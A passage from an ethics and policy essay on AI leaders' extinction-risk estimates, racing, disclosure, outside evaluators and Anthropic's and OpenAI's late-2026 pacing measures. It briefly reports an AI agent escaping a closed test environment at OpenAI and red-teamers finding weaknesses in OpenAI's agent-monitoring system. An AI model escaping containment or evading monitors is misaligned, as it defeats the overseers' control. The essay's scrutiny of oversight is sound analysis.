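Suppose two colleagues both think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone and a further 15% chance that it will produce a permanent dictatorship. If one gives her estimate for extinction and the other gives his for things going really badly, a newspaper will report 10% and 25%, and readers will think that one of them is much more worried. Altman's list of fears shows how easily this could happen. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he named two ways AI could go very badly. Humans could lose control of it, or one person, company or country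 could use it to gain enormous power. The second could be a disaster without causing human extinction.

The periods differ too, and they change as people repeat the figures. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly and then changes it to "by 2030". The 10% risk by the end of the decade that Altman called unacceptable seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. The shorter period implies a much higher annual risk. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or about 4% over the first four years, while reaching 10% in four years would take about 2.6% a year.

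To judge whether a company should race, we need at least two numbers, the risk of extinction if it races and the risk if it doesn't. Amodei's 25% is a single number for the whole world. Even if it were exact, Anthropic could have lowered the risk from 30% or raised it from 20%.

None of the figures comes from measurement either. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because AI has never caused an extinction and there is no record to calculate from. She cites a 2022 forecasting exercise in which 169 experts and forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, and the highest group median was 4.75%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20% and says anyone who estimates such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

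Shendruk is right that we shouldn't treat the numbers as statistics. But the same lack of data makes a confident low estimate as baseless as a confident high one. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Its reporters imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Knowing that the figure was a guess would not reassure us much.

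### Warning, confessing, advertising and asking for rules

When the head of an AI company says that AI might kill everyone, he may be warning us, confessing, advertising his product or asking for regulation. He may be doing several of these at once, some of them unintentionally.

A warning is useful if the people who hear it can do something about it. When Amodei warned about swarms of AI agents in September 2026, people who run computer systems could start preparing for them. Most people who hear only a probability of doom can do nothing about it except put pressure on their governments.

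A warning about AI is a confession only if the speaker mentions his own part, as in "what we are building could kill you." "AI could kill us all" makes AI sound like an outside threat. Amodei came closer to confessing in the same month when he said, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. That supports Coxon's accusation, but "the industry" includes all of Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. He has been more exact about what his researchers don't know, acknowledging in a remark quoted in Olson (2026), *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, that they understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

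Requests for regulation are easier to judge because we can see whom the proposed rule would restrain. When company leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023, PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* suggested that the move was strategic, and Sheehan later had a similar suspicion about Anthropic. Such suspicion is more reasonable when someone asks for regulation in general than when they ask for a rule that could block their own next model.

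### The sales pitch and Alexander's reply

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that these warnings are advertising. AI companies need vast amounts of capital, so they have to persuade investors that they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and saying that it could end history makes it sound that powerful. He writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He accepts that the danger may be real, but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it.

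Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which encouraged this reading. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thinks the companies are bragging about tools they describe as weapons.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the stronger charge that the companies made up the danger to raise their share prices, distract people from present harms or get governments to ban their competitors. He first points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, turned to activism the same year.

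Some people have also risked or given up money to warn of extinction. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

Second, Alexander argues that the leaders were worried before they had companies. In a recorded debate with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He didn't work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Alexander adds that such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

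He is convincing about where the fear came from, since he can't have invented it in 2013 to sell shares in a company he founded years later. But Serazio never said the fear was fake, and a sincere warning can still attract investors.

It is hard to say whether alarm about AI's dangers does attract investors. Altman told Fortune that going public in 2026 would be ill-advised for OpenAI "given everything happening with safety", so he at least didn't expect the alarm to help. Anthropic went ahead with its offering two months after Hubinger's post, and investors bought the shares. But on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic played down the danger in its document for investors, which would be odd if it expected the danger to attract them.

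If the leaders exaggerate the danger to sell software, as the marketing charge holds, they are dishonest, but they may not believe that they are putting anyone's life at risk. If Alexander's defence is right, they believe what they say and are building the technology anyway, which is much harder to justify.

### "Why not just stop?"

PC Gamer asked the obvious question in 2023. If these people seriously think that their work threatens humanity with extinction, why don't they just stop? *Current Affairs* put it more bluntly in a headline: *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Written out in full, the charge looks like this:

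1. Your company is helping to build something that has a serious chance of killing everyone.
2. If your company stopped, that chance would be smaller.
3. You should make that chance smaller if you can, unless doing so would cause something comparably bad.
4. Stopping would not cause anything comparably bad.
5. So your company should stop.

A leader who relies on the worse-company version of the racing argument accepts the first premise but denies the second. He says that the total risk goes up if company A stops. PC Gamer expected the answer that others would be less scrupulous. A leader who fears domination by an authoritarian state can instead accept the second premise and deny the fourth, because he thinks such domination would be comparably bad.

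A leader can consistently warn of extinction and build AI. They can even agree with the *Current Affairs* headline, "This product should not exist," and still think their company should build the product because others will build it regardless. Carlsmith believes roughly both.

But consistency is easy, and a leader who denies the second premise needs evidence for that denial. An estimate of the total risk doesn't provide it, for the reason given above. The second premise is also much more plausible if "your company" becomes "every company", so a leader who races only because others would carry on should want every company to slow down or stop together. Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026.

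Some leaders also deny the third premise without noticing. An executive who keeps building AI because it will cure diseases implies that the benefits are worth the risk of extinction. Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens is an even weaker reason to keep building.

### What a leader can no longer say

A leader who has stated the risk can't plead ignorance later. Knowledge is one of the four conditions for having dirty hands, and a public estimate is about the best evidence of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Altman won't give a number, but he can't plead ignorance either, because he has said that losing control of AI is one of two ways it could go very badly.

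The estimate also shifts the burden of proof to the company. We don't normally ask a company to justify making a product, but we do if it tells us that the product might kill us. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants governments to treat AI like other dangerous technologies and require developers to prove it is safe. No racing company could meet that standard today, and one that puts the risk at 25% isn't claiming to. It would have to argue that it should instead be judged by whether its racing makes everyone safer than they would otherwise be, and then prove that it does.

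This burden of proof would be unfair if it applied only to leaders who speak openly. Amodei would have a great deal to prove because he said 25%, while a rival who kept quiet would escape the burden, and every company's lawyers would recommend silence. So the burden has to depend on the evidence of danger that a leader has or ought to have, not on what he has admitted. Giving an honest estimate then adds nothing to his burden, though he can no longer pretend to be unaware of the danger.

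### The surgeon who doesn't ask

If a surgeon tells you that an operation has a 10% risk of death, then starts operating without waiting for your answer, you have been informed but haven't consented. Doctors tell patients about risks so that patients can refuse, and this surgeon hasn't given you that choice. She has treated you better than a surgeon who lies, because you can at least shout for help. But she still has no right to operate, even if it would have been sensible for you to agree.

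To make the case more like the AI race, suppose that you aren't ill. The operation might make you healthier than you have ever been, or it might kill you. The surgeon explains that if she doesn't operate, a clumsier colleague waiting in the corridor will, and that his operation has a 12% risk of death. If you could only choose between the two surgeons, you would choose her. But you would probably rather have the hospital remove them both, and you need her to help you call someone who can do that.

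A leader who states the risk meets his duty not to deceive the people he endangers, but not his duty to let them decide. He has had that second duty since he started to impose the risk. If it began only when he spoke, he could avoid it by keeping quiet. Once he has told people about the risk, though, he can't say that they have no reason to ask for a decision.

Amodei partly accepts this. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate. But people who have a say in how AI is used, and none in whether companies build it, haven't consented to its being built.

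The warnings have at least made it more likely that lawmakers will refuse to let the work continue. Axios reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. AI leaders may argue against the ban, just as a surgeon may advise a reluctant patient to have an operation, but they must stop developing superintelligence if Congress passes the ban.

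## What the public is owed: reasons, evidence and oversight

If you break down a neighbour's door to put out a fire, the neighbour can see from the scorch marks whether you had to. A company that races to keep AI out of worse hands leaves no such evidence. If it wins and all goes well, nobody learns how dangerous the rival's system would have been, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was right to race or was reckless and got lucky.

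A company that pleads necessity has to give evidence. Whether company A should race depends partly on how dangerous its own system is. A knows far more about that than anyone else, and it stands to make a fortune if the answer is favourable. The people it puts at risk can't judge its plea from the words "we had no choice". A can't ask them to take its word, because they never consented to the risk and no voter authorised its leaders.

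### Rules a company could announce

Philosophers use "publicity" to mean that someone can openly state the reasons for an act to the people it affects. Under the test Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an act that bears on other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only while the rule behind it was kept secret.

One of Kant's examples resembles the race for advanced AI. A small state fears that a growing neighbour will one day oppress it, so it adopts the rule of attacking such neighbours first. If it announced this rule, the stronger neighbour would attack first, so the announcement would bring about what the small state feared.

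The rule "We will build dangerous AI quickly if a worse developer might build it first" has the same defect in a milder form, because a rival who hears it has a reason to hurry. But AI leaders have said this for years and investors have kept funding them, so publicity hasn't defeated the plan. Kant would not have taken this as proof that the plan is just. He warned that people with overwhelming power have no need to hide their rules, and the same is true of a company that nobody can stop.

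Kant also thought that a rule is just if it *needs* publicity to work. Racing doesn't meet that standard, but "we will slow down if you do" does, because the offer can't influence a rival who hasn't heard it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. He required that people could accept the principles knowing that everyone else would know and accept them too, whereas Kant's test is whether a rule would still work if people knew about it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls added that citizens should be able to know the general beliefs that support the principles. Applying his idea to a company stretches it, though perhaps not by much if the company might kill everyone, because he was writing about a society's basic institutions.

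A principle that lets any developer race if it believes it is the safest would also let developers race when they are wrong about this. Two equally dangerous companies that each trusted their own estimates could then raise the total risk from 20% to 23%, as in the earlier example, so the people at risk have good reason to reject the principle. They have much less reason to reject a principle that lets a developer race if people with no stake in the result confirm that its racing lowers the total risk. If Rawls is right about publicity, outside checking is part of what makes racing acceptable.

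### Approving the type and reviewing the instance

Some justified wrongs work only in secret. A government can't ask voters whether its negotiator should lie to a kidnapper, because the kidnapper would hear about it. This is a problem for Dennis Thompson's view that politicians with dirty hands act with our consent, since nobody can consent to something they have never heard of.

In *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), Thompson suggested that citizens or their representatives approve a type of act in advance and review particular instances afterwards. For example, Parliament can debate whether negotiators may ever lie to kidnappers, and a committee can later examine what a particular negotiator did. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), he added that the decision to keep something secret must itself be public.

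Congress has never decided when a private company may endanger everybody in order to beat a worse one, and nobody has reviewed such racing afterwards. A later review would be useless if racing had already killed the people who would conduct it. But racing is a series of decisions, so reviewers could examine each model before the company builds the next one, though they would have to be quick. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that if a model helps to build its successor, any oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure to the public.

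### What a leader should disclose

A leader who pleads necessity should tell the public at least four things:

1. which rival they fear, and on what evidence;
2. how dangerous their own systems are, and how the total risk would change if they stayed out;
3. what would change their mind;
4. who can check all this, and what the company has kept from those people.

Company A might write: "We fear company B, which released its last two models after they failed safety tests. We put the risk at 15% for our next system and 25% for B's, and we think our racing adds 2 percentage points whoever wins. We will stop if outside testers find our system as dangerous as B's. Here are the testers' names and a list of what we didn't show them." B could then dispute the claim about its tests, and an outsider could ask how A estimated the 2 points.

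AI leaders do worst at telling the public which rival worries them and why. Altman named Google in his 2015 email to Musk, but the email was private and he gave no reason. A warning about unnamed "less careful developers" is no better, because no specific developer can respond to it.

They do better on risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for estimating both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that everyone else's models exist. The marginal risk matters most for the racing argument. He finds it odd, though, that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the main threats it assesses.

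OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. This is useful, but an explanation after the change doesn't let anyone hold the company to a condition it set beforehand.

### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it rates the dangers of its own models. The second covers February to July 2026 and is 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic would probably have left that out if it published these reports only to look good.

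The weakest part has been the section on automated research, which covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this section twice. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

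According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but said it might plausibly be higher. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

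"Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately summarized a central estimate just below two, but it would lead a reader to think Anthropic was fairly sure, which it wasn't. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, so the company was not hiding an imminent disaster. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, in which case a warning in November would be late.

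Five days after METR published this review, Anthropic told prospective shareholders, in an amended filing for its share offering, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's main study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most thorough outside check so far on how fast one of these companies is moving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.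 Anthropic could refuse individual requests, according to the same article, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. These rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A sceptic with only the index could therefore still believe that the pace has barely changed.

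METR had evidence beyond the index, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR says it found no such bottlenecks. This may be the most alarming finding in the study, and outsiders have to take it on trust.

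Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had explained in September why this matters. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She also thinks scientists outside the industry would strike a different balance between safety and speed, because they stand to lose as much from a catastrophe as company staff do but gain much less from going faster.

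### Evaluators with desks and no powers

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

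METR has worked under both a right to redact and a veto, which is the greater power. In June it published a test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). In October three of its staff worked under older terms to assess Anthropic's claims about misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out those terms.

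| METR's work in 2026 | What it examined | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say so |

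OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though less far. Altman said in September that he supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. A month later, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR staff member and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment from the companies for this work. The companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure use. Donors cover its other costs, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

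Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that, he expects something more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He expects evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fifth as much to eventually apply for jobs there. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

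Karpf's larger objection is that the industry should not pace or police itself at all. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that he can revise them when they get in the company's way.

The comparison with Enron is too harsh on METR. Enron paid Andersen, whereas Anthropic doesn't pay METR. METR also published its finding that Anthropic had understated the acceleration only two weeks before the company's shares began trading. But Karpf is right that METR lacks power over Anthropic. METR can report that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, but it can't make the company slow down or stop it from taking back the desks METR uses. Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so.

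Amodei partly agrees with Karpf, since he wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. Such a law would meet the objection only if a public authority, rather than the company, chose the evaluators and decided what they could see and publish.

### What the law requires

Current law is much weaker than that. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety, and Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and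 details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they leave out. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the dangers and to report serious incidents to regulators.

So a company has to disclose some of the risk, but nobody requires it to show that racing is necessary. It could comply with all these rules without naming a rival or estimating what would happen if it stayed out of the race.

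Investors have stronger rights than the public. Under American securities law, a company that sells shares to the public must disclose the material risks to their money, and buyers can sue if its registration statement misleads them. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share offering. But a registration statement is a poor substitute for an account to the public, because a company writes it for people who want to know whether they will lose their investment, and people who own no shares may care much more about whether AI will kill them. As Mowshowitz complained, Anthropic played down the danger of AI in its filing.

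### When a company may keep secrets

Anthropic says it can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Brinsa reports that he also argued the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

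One way to judge such reasons is to ask whether the company could defend its rule of secrecy in public without revealing the secrets. "We withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break into our systems" passes easily, because almost anyone could accept it, including people who will never see the details. "We withhold findings that would frighten investors" fails Kant's test, because investors who knew the rule would be frightened by the silence.

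McCandlish's rule, "we withhold methods that would help rivals go faster", is harder to judge. People who fear a race have a good reason to accept it, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research might add more risk than public scrutiny would remove. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's sales and make the racing argument very hard to check. The company cites dangerous rivals as its reason both for racing and for hiding evidence about how fast it is racing, and a reckless company could do the same.

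The rule is therefore acceptable only if someone other than the company decides which details it covers. Anthropic has met Thompson's demand that secrecy itself be public, because it gave its reason and let METR describe what was missing. But Anthropic decided what to redact, and METR could only object.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the study at all. He also endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could read the full evidence in a closed session and question the people who produced it. Leaks would be a risk, as they are with the military secrets Congress already handles. But Congress isn't building a rival model, so a company that refused to show it the evidence would need a better reason than fear of helping competitors.

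## Restraint while the race goes on

Suppose Congress studied the evidence and agreed that company A is right to race. A would still have to choose how fast to go and what precautions to take. It couldn't defend every choice by saying that the race was necessary, because necessity justifies only the harm that the race requires.

A wartime commander may have to bomb an arms factory, knowing that the bombs will kill some of its workers, because the weapons made there would kill many more people. He is not permitted to bomb the town beside it as well. Destroying the factory is enough to stop the weapons, so the deaths in the town would save nobody.

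The rule also limits how he attacks the factory. If he can destroy it just as surely at night, when it is nearly empty, he has to wait until night. If flying lower would spare the nearby houses but expose his crews to more gunfire, he should accept some extra danger to the crews. And he can't add a shipyard to his targets just because shipbuilders in his own country want to be rid of a competitor.

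A's duty not to endanger people still counts against all the risk A imposes, so A must justify each part of that risk, not just racing in general. It has to choose the least dangerous way of staying in the race, go no faster than the threat requires, and take no extra risks for advantages unrelated to the threat.

### How much speed the threat demands

By racing, A lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 25% to 23%. That shows only that its present speed is better than staying out. Suppose A could race more slowly, so that the race added 1 percentage point of risk instead of 2, but A's chance of winning fell from 40% to 35%. The total risk would be:

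0.35 × (15 + 1) + 0.65 × (25 + 1) = 22.5

The slower pace is safer, so A has no justification for the faster one. But if slowing down cut A's chance of winning to 25%, the total risk would be 23.5% and A should keep the faster pace. Because A's system is ten points safer than its rival's, the rule can require A to give up as much as 10 points of its chance of winning for each point of risk it can remove.

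How fast A needs to go also depends on the position it needs. Neither A nor its rival can ever slow down if each insists on being a month ahead of the other, but both can if each is content to stay within three months of the other.

Some precautions follow from the racing argument itself. A company that races to keep AI out of worse hands has to guard its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it.

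The ban on unrelated advantages is harder to apply, because a company can say that it needs customers to pay for its chips. Sometimes that will be true, but it justifies only the risks A must take to earn enough to stay in the race. It wouldn't justify releasing a model before testing is finished in order to take a market from a competitor that is at least as careful.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

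On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several measures in his second essay on pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The details below come from Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

| Area | What Anthropic has done |
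|---|---|
| Next model | Delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the delay, though far from all of it. |
| Staff | Begun moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. They come from the teams that advance the frontier and include several senior leaders. |
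| Research with new models | Adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. |
| Public release | Paused general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for misuse improved. |
| Internal use | Limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more tests. |

The main purpose of the delay is to protect the next model's weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

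He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News also reports his estimate that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese companies. Six weeks is a large part of a lead that small, but it is modest compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. If METR is right that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, it would still improve them about 1.8 times as fast if it lost six weeks every year.

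Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can't conclude much from the number alone, since an issue could be trivial or could let a spy steal the model weights. But a company that feared theft by an authoritarian state had a strong reason to look for them early.

### Fourteen days or ninety

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter 14-day wait to pressure from investors and the race.

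A wait of 14 days needn't cost 14 days of progress, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would let them work *r* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs them *W* − *W*/*r* days. These are the costs for some invented values of *r*:

| Speed of research with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
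| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule is well designed because it slows a company most when each new model speeds up research most, which is when people could most easily lose control. But a two-week delay can set the company back by two weeks at most.

Amodei can consistently ask for a law requiring a 60-day wait and impose only 14 days on his own company, because a law would also hold back his rivals, and Anthropic loses ground if it waits alone. Still, if new models doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back 30 days, and it has just accepted a delay of at least 42. Anthropic could reply that it would lose that time again with every frontier model. To judge whether 14 days is really the longest it can wait alone, we would need to know how much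 each new model speeds up its research.

### Whether the delay counts against earlier speed

If Anthropic can accept a six-week delay now, perhaps it could have accepted one earlier. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the company's doubled pace with Amodei's own calls to slow down. If some of that speed wasn't needed to counter the threat, the risk it added was unjustified.

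Amodei's defence is that circumstances have changed. In his September essay, he writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, and he says that using them to study alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models can teach researchers a great deal.

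The threat from rivals may have changed too. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic is less worried about China because American companies have made it harder for Chinese ones to train on their models' answers. He adds that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about the same amount this autumn. If he is right, Anthropic has room to slow down that it didn't have before.

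Amodei's defence works for alignment research in 2023, since a pause then would have given researchers more time with models from which they could learn little. It works less well for security. Stolen weights were less dangerous in 2023, but Anthropic didn't need to wait for a more deceptive model to start protecting its weights. The public would also have benefited from more time to deliberate in 2023. The comparison with bacteria also doesn't explain why he still called a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026, when he thought powerful AI might be only a year or so away.

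Anthropic may have moved faster than necessary earlier on without knowing it. A commander who bombs a factory and then learns that the enemy had abandoned it has an excuse if he checked carefully first. Anthropic has a similar excuse if it kept asking how much slower it could go. Critics shouldn't treat the delay as an admission of guilt, because companies that expect that reaction will be less willing to delay.

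### OpenAI's statement of the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

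The proposal reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) is to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of danger, because a model becomes more dangerous if a company runs a million copies of it or gives it access to more computers, even if it predicts text no better.

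In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) jokingly implied that Altman could do something about it. Altman could set a first limit for OpenAI without waiting for anyone. He and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. That argument supports a looser limit while OpenAI acts alone, but it doesn't justify having no limit.

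OpenAI's conduct is more impressive than its statement. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. That pause may have set OpenAI back more than the six-week delay will set back Anthropic. But the need to stop is easier to see after your own system has escaped, so Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint without an emergency.

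### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the policy by which it decides what precautions its most dangerous models need. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

1. It would rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed.
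2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause at the time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 because its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. The announcement still linked to the 2025 update as OpenAI's framework.

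There is a reasonable case for the clause. If a rival has already given everyone a model that helps with cyberattacks, OpenAI may protect almost no one by withholding the same help. The new monitoring safeguards also add about 20% to its computing costs, and a company that bears such costs alone may lose to a careless rival.

However, OpenAI owes its safeguards to the public, not to its rivals. If the enemy starts bombing towns, our commander still may not bomb theirs, because the people there haven't done anything to lose their protection. A rival's carelessness can change what a precaution achieves, but OpenAI still has a duty to take the precautions that work.

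Relaxing safeguards can also undermine the reason for racing. Suppose A's rival drops its safeguards and the risk from its system rises from 25% to 30%. If A relaxes its own, the risk from A's system rises from 15% to 20% but A keeps its 40% chance of winning. If A keeps its safeguards, its chance of winning falls to 30%. With the race adding 2 points either way, the total risk is:

A relaxes: 0.4 × (20 + 2) + 0.6 × (30 + 2) = 28

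A does not relax: 0.3 × (15 + 2) + 0.7 × (30 + 2) = 27.5

So A should keep its safeguards even though it will probably lose. Relaxing them would be better only if keeping them left A with less than about a 27% chance of winning.

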